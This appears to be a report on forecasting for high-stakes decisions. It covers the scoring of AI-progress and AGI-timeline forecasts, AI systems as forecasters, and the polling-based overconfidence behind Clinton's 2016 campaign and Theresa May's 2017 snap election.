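A decision-maker also needs to be given the forecast as a number. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff considered the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. Their staff put its chances at about 30 percent, but the chiefs told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, thought readers would understand this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

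A useful record need not take decades to build. Suppose an adviser has made 20 separate claims at 90 percent confidence. If he is calibrated, about 18 should come true. If his true accuracy on such claims is 70 percent, he has only about a 4 percent chance of getting 18 or more right. It is reasonable to ask someone who advises on irreversible decisions for 20 short-term forecasts, and scoring them costs almost nothing. Gardner and Tetlock argued on Cato Unbound that a programme costing millions can pay for itself by very slightly reducing the chance of a mistake costing trillions.

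Such a record is much less helpful for rare disasters. Checking whether an adviser's 1 percent means 1 percent takes hundreds of such claims, and nobody has made hundreds of scored forecasts about wars between great powers. The average Brier score can even hide the most important failure. A forecaster who gives no chance to a world war that then breaks out adds only 0.001 to her average over 1,000 forecasts. Tetlock and Mellers remarked that analysts who were wrong only once, and missed World War III, should not expect public acclaim. They also doubted that a correct "no" is always reassuring. If Chinese and Japanese ships confront each other in the East China Sea and nobody dies before the deadline, a forecaster who gave a fatal clash a low probability gets a good score, even if a nervous junior officer nearly caused one.

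## Forecasts of AI progress and how they scored

From June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

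### The same mistake on four questions

Three of the questions asked how well AI would score on standard tests: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects; and QuALITY, questions about long passages of text. Another asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems performed at gold level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

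| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| MMLU score | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| QuALITY score | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
| All four, if independent | about 1 in 32,000 | about 1 in 500 |

The bottom row multiplies the four probabilities, which would be correct if the questions were independent. But the superforecasters are much more likely to have made one mistake than to have had 1 in 32,000 bad luck. Anyone who underestimated how fast AI in general would improve would have been wrong on all four questions, in the same direction.

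Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI progress will be fast. If progress is fast, each of the four results has a 60 percent chance, and if it isn't, each has about a 4 percent chance. She then gives each result about a 10 percent chance, as the superforecasters did on average. The chance of all four happening together is about 1 in 77, whereas multiplying her four forecasts as if they were independent would give 1 in 10,000.

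A single mistake about AI is weak evidence about the superforecasters' judgment on other subjects, so they may be better forecasters than the table suggests. But the mistake is a problem for anyone who consults them about AI. If a government asks them how AI will affect cyberattacks, employment and weapons, underestimating the pace of AI progress will distort all three answers.

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7 percent on the MATH test by June 2022. Many thought a score above 20 percent was extremely unlikely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that their forecasts were far too low and that machine learning experts did even worse. Steinhardt himself forecast later scores well. The best scores reached 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th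 percentiles of his predictions, both close to the middle.

### Hydrogen, trend lines and long-run risk

The tournament's participants overestimated progress in two technologies outside AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

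In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen. Their better scores on AI may therefore be partly due to enthusiasm for their subject. A decision-maker can't correct forecasts by assuming that technology always arrives earlier than predicted.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Much like Tetlock's experts, though, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This is partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did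 not beat the rule that extended the trend.

The organizers also hoped to learn whose views about human extinction to trust. They divided the participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. How well someone forecast MATH is therefore little evidence of how far to trust their views on whether AI will destroy us. With only 38 resolved questions, though, the comparison could have missed a weak relationship.

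Other questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI is usually defined as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Superforecasters gave this 1 percent and domain experts 9 percent. Suppose the planner's irreversible step, which gains 10 or loses 60, fails only if AGI exists by 2030. The step is worth 9.3 on average if the chance is 1 percent and 3.7 if it is 9 percent, so she would go ahead on either group's forecast. But it loses on average if the chance is above about 14 percent, and at 20 percent it is worth −4. She can't work out from four related misses how far to raise the estimate, but they are a good reason not to rely on the experts' figure being within five points of the truth.

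### Who came closest after 2025

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared the previous 18 months of AI progress with what people had expected. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months typically took between six and eighteen.

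Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and scored his own forecasts along with everyone else's.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 40 percent at the end of 2025, 94 percent by September 2026 |
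| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks AI completes 80 percent of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4 percent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 percent |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

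On the first two tests Todd was more bullish than most of the panel, so most of the others were further off.

Todd thinks he made two errors. AI began improving faster in 2024, and since he didn't know whether this would last, he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also extended test scores in a straight line. Steady progress that raises a score from 2 to 4 percent can later raise it from 10 to about 20 percent in the same amount of time, so a forecaster who adds only 2 points to 10 percent will guess much too low.

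The worst misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that it would happen that year. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

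It doesn't follow that company leaders are the best forecasters of AI. People who always predict rapid progress will look accurate whenever progress is rapid. Eighteen months in a single field is only one test of their judgment, however many benchmarks it includes. Their statements were also often too vague to score the way Tetlock scored his experts' predictions.

Some other forecasters did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. Todd's forecast for a year later was lower, at 32 percent. The survey respondents were almost exactly right on a test of machine learning research, too high on one of fixing software (88 percent forecast,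 81 actual), and too low on one of cybersecurity (62 forecast, 82 actual). They also underestimated the combined annualized revenue of three leading AI companies, which they expected to be $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion.

AI researchers haven't always underestimated AI progress. In 2016, 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the predictions after ChatGPT appeared and judged them "just right" overall. The long run of underestimates therefore comes mostly from the 2020s. It may not continue, and a forecaster who now doubles every estimate could easily overestimate progress.

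### How the expected date of AGI has moved

Forecasts of AGI are harder to score because AGI hasn't arrived. We can still look at how much they have changed and why.

The best-known survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Its median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). A similar survey the year before gave a median of 2060. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, the median was 2116, compared with 2164 in the earlier survey.

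It is hard to see why employers would need 69 years to adopt machines that do everything better than people. Sarma and colleagues also note that reframing a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Planners therefore have reason not to treat 2047 as accurate to within a decade.

The AI Futures Project, the group that has proposed delaying superintelligence, revises its dates more often and explains why. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then improves itself to superintelligence during 2027. Todd points out that the scenario described the authors' single most likely course of events, and that their median dates were later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Company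 valuations and scores on a software test were behind schedule, while revenue was slightly ahead. By then Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expected full coding automation in 2029, and Eli Lifland expected it in the early 2030s.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the median forecasts for an "Automated Coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and from early 2032 to mid-2030 for Lifland, mainly because AI agents' coding had improved faster than the forecasters expected. An Automated Coder is AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. By August 2026, the forecasters thought events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

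Ideally, forecasters revise their dates both earlier and later. A forecaster who knows that her next revision will bring the date forward should bring it forward now. Frequent revisions alone therefore aren't a sign of bad judgment, but they are a reason for caution before doing something permanent based on this quarter's median.

The largest revision came in November, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on Anthropic. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI might account for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. METR thought faster growth in training compute could not explain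 the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had given this only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

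Others said they had been wrong too. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), an article in the military publication Defense One, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had written that models were becoming more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists him among those who changed their minds, now expecting superintelligence by 2030.

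These experts deserve credit for such admissions, but we should be careful about counting them as independent evidence, because many of the experts were responding to the same METR report. If its estimate is too high, they will all have revised their forecasts too far, like the analysts in the first section who read the same intelligence.

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer largely confirming METR's findings, then became uncomfortable with his own conclusion. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's report is evidence only about the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take decades usually doubt the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to a system better than experts at everything, because AI may lack data in other fields. METR did not study that step. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*,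 compared popular extrapolations with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations put the length of task that AI can complete 80 percent of the time at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

### Wrong medians and narrow ranges

A forecaster can be wrong about AI in two ways that call for different remedies. Her median may be too late, so that events keep happening before she expects them, or her range may be too narrow, so that events keep falling outside it. In this report, overconfidence means only the second error. If AGI arrives in 2028, a forecaster who gave a median of 2035 and a range of 2027 to 2060 had a poor median, but she did not claim to know more than she did.

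Todd's forecasts were clearly too slow, but there is little evidence that his ranges were too narrow. Of the five results he scored, two fell outside his ranges. If these were 80 percent ranges, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts her January forecast of the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take a person, at which AI would succeed half the time by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. Within two months a new model had reached about 12 hours. Even if AI then improved only at its slower, long-run rate, it would reach about 35 hours by December, well above her median but still inside her range.

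The superforecasters' 2.3 percent forecast for Olympiad gold by mid-2025 is more worrying, as is the 5 percent forecast for a Millennium Prize problem. Events that well-calibrated people consider this unlikely happen occasionally, but here they happened repeatedly in one field.

The AI Futures Project's miss in November looks like another of these, but is less certain. In August, the boldest version of its model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. The project took METR's report to imply 1.7. Attributing 80 percent of the extra speed to AI gives roughly the same figure: 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. But METR also found that the total speed-up could be as low as 1.1 under other assumptions about how hard the tests were. AI's contribution would then be a factor of only 1.08, and the model would not have been wrong.

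The same authors' published dates show why a planner should ask for more than a median. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each gave a date by which they thought there was a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of an Automated Coder:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
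| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

A government that had planned around Lifland's median alone would have had to redo its plan in November, when he came to expect an even more capable system in 2027. His full forecast would have led it to prepare for 2027 also, because he had already given an Automated Coder a 10 percent chance of arriving by June of that year. A range of 43 years can still guide a decision that goes badly only if AI arrives early, because that decision depends on the first column.

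### Asking an AI instead

AI systems have become good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* compared them with superforecasters on its test, ForecastBench. At the time, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better) and the superforecasters had 0.081. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate that would close the gap in a little over a year. The institute's median projection was that they would draw level in late 2026, with a 95 percent range from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This was slightly earlier than the median projection and within the 95 percent range.

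The institute's expert panel did less well with a similar question. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. AI had matched the benchmark within five months. Beating it is harder, so the forecasts may not all prove wrong.

People disagree about how much this means. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the human scores come from a single 2024 exercise that used different questions. It added that many questions reward quick access to data, and that with enough AI entries one will eventually win by luck. The institute accepts that the comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time. The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids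 this problem by giving humans and bots the same questions. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters there beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. The gap had been 20 points a year earlier.

So a leader can now quickly and cheaply get a forecast nearly as good as the best human forecasters', at least on ordinary questions. But irreversible decisions often depend on other kinds of questions.

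Leaders need conditional forecasts of what will happen if they act. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought AI had since improved but was still behind the best superforecasters.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose an AI company is equally likely to have a large lead or a small one. If it pauses development, its rival will overtake it 10 percent of the time when the lead is large and 60 percent when it is small. Companies know how large their lead is, and they pause 80 percent of the time when it is large and 20 percent when it is small. This means 80 percent of the companies that pause have a large lead, and rivals will overtake 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 percent of those that pause. But if a government orders every company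 to pause, rivals will overtake 35 percent. A forecast of 20 percent would be correct for the question "if a company pauses, will its rival overtake it?", but a government deciding whether to order a pause needs the 35 percent figure.

To study whether AI can tell these questions apart, researchers at the institute are having it forecast games of *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which nobody can do with a real government. If AI does well in the game, that will be encouraging, but the results may not carry over to politics, which lacks a game's fixed rules.

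Nobody can score the answers to long-range questions in time. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes one company's system being asked about a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. It may be many years before anyone knows whether its answer was good. The 2022 tournament found no link between people's short-run accuracy and their views of long-run risk, so for machines as well as people, an excellent record on questions that resolve within months is weak evidence of accuracy on long-range ones.

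AI systems don't seem to correct the human error in forecasting AI progress. Alexander writes that the top AI systems at forecasting, like the top human forecasters, have underestimated AI progress every year, although some experts don't think there is a real problem. Agreement between the two should not reassure a leader much, because both may be making the same mistake.

### From AI capabilities to politics

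The people who best forecast AI capabilities are now known as forecasters of AI in general. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that these reputations don't carry over to politics. Nardo's main example is Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. It correctly predicted chatbots that reason by writing notes to themselves, then AI agents, and it got the size of training runs about right. But it also predicted a great surge of AI propaganda, an internet split into ideological camps, and chatbots that shift people's political views, and these mostly didn't happen. *AI 2027* has a similar record so far. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it predicted that China would bring its AI companies and computing power under central control by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with each other.

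Nardo's explanation is that a forecaster can predict capabilities by extrapolating a steady trend, even when the result sounds like science fiction. There is no such trend for predicting whether the United States and China will negotiate or how the public will react to an AI accident.

Two documents with overlapping authors are a small sample, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. The 421 people in Epoch AI's study forecast most of the benchmarks well, but they predicted that 2 percent of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and only about 0.6 percent did. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment, so people who follow AI closely do get some things outside the laboratory right.

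If Nardo is right, a government should be wary of taking its whole forecast from one group. Someone who predicted the last three years of benchmarks may be the best guide to what AI will do next year, but no better than Tetlock's experts at predicting how Beijing will respond. The 2027 forecasts also depend on politics. The AI Futures Project's August dates assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, and its November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Whether a slowdown happens is a political question that some of the governments reading the forecast will help decide.

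## Clinton in 2016 and May in 2017: campaigns run on a lead

Hillary Clinton in 2016 and the British prime minister Theresa May in 2017 both relied on a lead in the polls and were disappointed, even though elections should be among the easier political events to forecast, since pollsters can ask voters what they intend to do and soon check their forecasts against the count. Clinton lost the American presidency to Donald Trump. May called an election three years early to enlarge her majority in Parliament, and lost the majority she had. Clinton's lead was weaker than it looked in the states that decided the result, while most of May's disappeared during the campaign.

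### One lead, several probabilities

An American presidential candidate needs 270 of 538 electoral votes to win, and nearly every state gives all its votes to the candidate who comes first. In 2016, forecasters largely agreed on the most likely result. Votamatic (2016) forecast 323 electoral votes for Clinton, and *Final Projections 2016* (Wang, 2016) gave the same total as the single most likely outcome.

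Forecasters disagreed about how safe Clinton's lead was. In a review of the polls' performance, Kennedy, Saad and colleagues (2018) reported that estimates of her chance of winning ranged from 71 percent to over 99 percent. The lowest came from FiveThirtyEight, the website of the forecaster Nate Silver. In its post-mortem, FiveThirtyEight noted that other models gave her 85, 92, 98 and over 99 percent, using basically the same data. Betting markets gave her about 82 percent, and Trump's own campaign gave him 30 percent.

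The gap is easiest to understand from the method of Sam Wang, a neuroscientist who ran the Princeton Election Consortium, because it came down to one assumption. Wang first combined the state polls to find how far they would all have to move, in the same direction, to produce a tie. On election day this lead, L, was 2.2 points. He then chose a typical size, σ, for the error that the polls might share. The chance of a Clinton win was

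F(L/σ),

where F is the cumulative t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which resembles the usual bell curve but gives extreme errors more probability. With L at 2.2 points, the formula gives these results:

| Assumed shared error (σ) | Clinton's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 99 percent |
| 1.1 points | 93 percent |
| 2 points | 82 percent |
| 4 points | 69 percent |

Wang's site used about half a point and for some time showed a 98 to 99 percent chance of a Clinton win. Two days before the vote, Wang (2016) accepted in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability* that 1.1 points was more reasonable, but he thought it improper to change the calculation so late. After the election, the Princeton Election Consortium (2016) put FiveThirtyEight's equivalent figure at about four points. The last row of the table is close to FiveThirtyEight's 71 percent, so this assumption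 accounts for nearly all the difference between the two forecasts.

Wang chose such a small error because he treated the day-to-day movement of his combined margin as a measure of the error the states shared. He also relied on a handful of earlier elections in which the final margin had been off by less than a point. But daily movement cannot reveal a constant bias, just as steady readings from a bathroom scale cannot reveal that it always reads two kilos too high. Wang made much the same comparison in 2020, when the Princeton Election Consortium published his explanation of the mistake. He wrote that assuming a two-point error would have given Clinton a 68 percent chance of winning, but he calculated this from a lead of 1.1 points rather than the 2.2 he had published in 2016.

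### Three upsets at once

The same problem appears in state-by-state forecasts. According to Chance's *Epic Fail?*, FiveThirtyEight's polls-only forecast on election morning gave Trump a 21.1 percent chance in Michigan, 23.0 percent in Pennsylvania and 16.5 percent in Wisconsin. He won all three. If the polling errors were independent, the chance of that was 0.211 × 0.230 × 0.165, or 0.8 percent. If the states shared their errors completely, any error large enough to give him Wisconsin would also have given him the other two, so the chance was 16.5 percent. As Simply Statistics' *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016) pointed out, FiveThirtyEight's simulations allowed for strong correlation between states, so its figure for three upsets was much higher than 0.8 percent.

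Daily Kos (2016) listed the states Trump would have to win, giving Clinton an 88 or 99 percent chance of winning several of them, and concluded that she would be president unless there was "a categorical, industry-wide polling error" on the scale of 1948. She lost after a much smaller error. National polls missed by about two points, which is normal, but Clinton fell short of her polls by four points in Michigan, five in Pennsylvania and six in Wisconsin. In California, which she was certain to carry, she beat her polls by more than five points.

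FiveThirtyEight was also uncertain because about 12 percent of voters in the final national polls were undecided or backed minor candidates, compared with 3 percent in 2012. If these voters split three to two for one candidate, the margin moves by 2.4 points when they make up 12 percent of the electorate, but by only 0.6 points when they make up 3 percent. Late deciders in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania favored Trump.

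More evidence did not help forecasters who treated it as independent. The statistician Andrew Gelman helped update a forecast on election day with early-voting tallies. He explained in *Election forecasting updating error* (2016) that the tallies agreed with the polls, which created a false feeling of near-certainty because the update ignored correlations in the early-voting data.

Trump's victory is good evidence against the 99 percent forecast but little evidence against the more moderate ones. FiveThirtyEight gave him about 29 times the chance of winning that a 1 percent forecast did, but only about twice the chance that a 15 percent forecast did. Quanta Magazine (2016) also criticized FiveThirtyEight for stating Clinton's chance as 71.4 percent, since a slightly different assumption about shared error would have changed the figure substantially. The objection to near-certainty did not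 depend on knowing the result. Washington Monthly (2016) quoted a message that Silver posted three days before the vote, calling a forecast of 98 or 99 percent "not defensible based on the empirical evidence".

### What a safe lead does to a campaign

Wang wanted his forecasts to help activists decide where to work. Whether Clinton's chance was 91 or 99 percent, he told them, the presidential race was "basically settled", so they should put their effort into races for Congress. This was reasonable advice if he was right about the polls. (One of the Senate races he recommended was in Wisconsin, so anyone who took him at his word there may have helped Clinton by accident.)

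Suppose a campaign can add one point to its margin in a state where it leads by four. The extra point changes the result only if the campaign would otherwise have lost by less than a point. If polling errors follow a bell curve and the typical error is 1.5 points, the chance of this is about 0.3 percent. If the typical error is four points, the chance is about 5 percent. A campaign that assumes the smaller error when the larger one is correct will therefore undervalue defending the state by a factor of more than fifteen, and it can't reallocate its time after election day.

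Clinton's travel suggests her campaign thought Michigan and Wisconsin were safe. Devine (2018), in *What if Hillary Clinton Had Gone to Wisconsin?*, counted 101 public campaign visits by her between late July and election day. She made 23 to Florida, 18 to Pennsylvania, 17 to North Carolina, 15 to Ohio, five to Michigan and none to Wisconsin, though her running mate, Tim Kaine, went to Wisconsin six times. No major-party nominee had skipped the state since Richard Nixon in 1972.

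Clinton's side had a three-to-one national advertising advantage from June to the end of October, according to *Campaign Committee Ads*. But WPR's *Trump Outpaces Clinton In Wisconsin TV Ads* reported that she and her allies ran no ads in Wisconsin between mid-September and mid-October, while Trump and a group supporting him ran about 2,400. Wesleyan Media Project's *2016 Election Study Published* (2017) found that her unexpected losses came in states where she had not advertised until the last week.

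Overconfidence may not be the whole explanation. Devine cites a journalistic account in which people close to the campaign said they kept Clinton out of Michigan because her support there fell whenever the election was in the news. They also feared that a visit would signal weakness and encourage the Republicans.

### Would Wisconsin have saved her?

Only weak evidence suggests that a few more Clinton rallies would have changed the result of the 2016 election, even though about 77,700 votes separated the candidates in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin combined.

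Devine compared counties in the contested states, allowing for their population, their 2012 vote and the balance of advertising. Overall, visits by any of the four candidates for president and vice president had no clear effect on the vote. Clinton's visits to Pennsylvania were an exception, each adding about 1.2 points to her share in the county she visited. There were weaker signs of an effect in Michigan, and Devine found no sign that her visits backfired. He studied visits that candidates chose to make, not ones assigned at random, so we cannot infer from his results what a visit to Wisconsin would have done. In WPR's *Presidential candidate visits rarely gain votes*, he also reported little evidence that visits moved votes across the elections from 2008 to 2020. Heersink, Peterson and Peterson found that both Clinton's and Trump's visits in 2016 raised donations to the opponent as well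 as to the visiting candidate.

Electoral College arithmetic is a stronger objection. Clinton would have had 278 electoral votes if she had won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. Without Pennsylvania's 20, she would have had 258 and still lost, and Pennsylvania was the state she visited most after Florida. Sides, Tesler and Vavreck (2018) likewise concluded in *Identity Crisis* that her advantages in advertising and field organization had some effect but not enough to win her the election.

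So the campaign probably defended Michigan and Wisconsin too little, but Clinton did not lose the presidency because of this mistake alone. With three times its rival's advertising, the campaign could have taken some inexpensive precautions, such as running a few television ads in Wisconsin throughout the autumn and treating bad news from any one Midwestern state as a warning about the others.

### A 20-point lead with seven weeks to go

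Theresa May announced on 18 April 2017 that she wanted an election on 8 June. She had a working majority of 17, and the next election was not due until 2020. In *Theresa May Called a Snap Election and the Election Snapped Back*, Zillman (2017) counted at least seven times May had promised not to call an early election.

May had good reasons for calling an early election, which Kellner (2017) set out the next day in *May's Election Gamble*. Two recent polls put her Conservatives 21 points ahead of Labour. She was about to negotiate Britain's departure from the European Union, and her majority was so small that a few rebels in her own party could defeat any compromise she reached. A majority of 60 or more would free her from them. If she waited, the economy might weaken, or Labour might replace its unpopular leader, Jeremy Corbyn.

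But if May lost her majority, she could not undo the election. The Conservatives won 42.4 percent of the vote to Labour's 40.0, and their seats fell from 330 to 317, short of a majority in the House of Commons. May remained prime minister, but she now needed other parties' votes as she negotiated Brexit.

| Forecast | What it expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of experts, average | Conservatives ahead by 14 points, with a majority of 92 | Ahead by 2.4 points, no majority |
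| Final polls, average | Conservatives ahead by 8 points | Ahead by 2.4 points |
| YouGov's statistical model | 302 Conservative seats | 317 |
| Other published seat forecasts | 335 to 387 Conservative seats | 317 |
| Forecast based on whom voters expected to win | 77 percent chance of a Conservative majority, 20 percent of no majority for anyone | No majority |

The expert and polling figures come from Bartle's *Why the Conservatives lost their majority—but still won*, and the others from a comparison on the politics site Good Authority. Only YouGov's model in that comparison predicted the lost majority, although its seat total was 15 too low, almost as far off as the nearest rival's, which was 18 too high. It also appeared late in the campaign, too late to influence May's decision.

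The betting odds were wrong in the same direction. The statistics magazine Significance looked at 17 sets of bookmakers' odds on the last day, and none made a hung parliament the most likely outcome. The average error it reports implies that the bookmakers gave a Conservative majority about an 84 percent chance, which leaves roughly one chance in six for something else. Events with a one-in-six chance happen often, so a single election cannot show that 84 percent was too high. The seat forecasts are harder to excuse, because their spread of 52 seats looks like a generous allowance for error and the result still fell 18 seats below it.

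### Why the lead shrank

The Conservative lead fell from about 20 points in April to 2.4 in the election result. Polls showed most of this drop as it happened, and the final ones put the lead at 8 points. The remaining 5.6 points were polling error. If the April polls were wrong by the same amount, May's real lead when she called the election was about 14 points, and the campaign eliminated most of it.

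When pollsters asked people in April how they would vote, hardly anyone expected an election soon. Many had not thought about it, and few had strong party loyalties to keep their answers fixed. Bartle reports that 19 percent of voters identified with no party in 2015, compared with 5 percent in 1964, and that only 64 percent of those who voted in both 2015 and 2017 chose the same party twice. He thinks the campaign returned both parties to roughly the support expected from the state of the economy, satisfaction with the government, and public weariness with spending cuts. On this view, the 20-point lead was temporary, and May mistook it for her normal level of support.

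Labour also had seven weeks to respond. It accepted that Britain would leave the European Union, which made May's favourite subject much less contentious. It offered to abolish university tuition fees and tax the rich more. People who disliked the Conservatives could see that the contest was now between two parties, and 58 percent of 2015 Green voters switched to Labour. Corbyn decided at the last minute to attend a televised debate that May had declined to join. A leader in AI faces the same difficulty, since a rival can respond to whatever the leader does with its lead.

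Calling the election also changed what voters were judging. In April they were comparing a fairly popular prime minister with an opposition in disarray. For the campaign she had to publish a manifesto, in which she proposed using more of elderly people's estates to pay for their care. Opponents called it a dementia tax, and May withdrew the plan within days while insisting that nothing had changed. In one week the share of people who thought the Conservatives had plenty of well-considered policies fell from 25 to 12 percent. Labour's share rose from 10 to 24 percent over the month of May. Her slogan was "strong and stable", but she had already broken her promise not to hold an election, and the retreat on care made such reversals look habitual.

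These effects explain why the margin of error in an April poll was a poor guide to May's risk. It covered the chance that the pollster had questioned an unrepresentative sample, but not the chance that voters would change their minds over the next seven weeks, either because the parties persuaded them or because May herself put them off.

### Judging the decision without the result

Calling May's decision foolish because it failed is outcome bias, the mistake of judging the quality of a choice by how it turned out. A good bet with a 90 percent chance of success still loses one time in ten. A fair judgment of her decision depends on what she could have known on 18 April.

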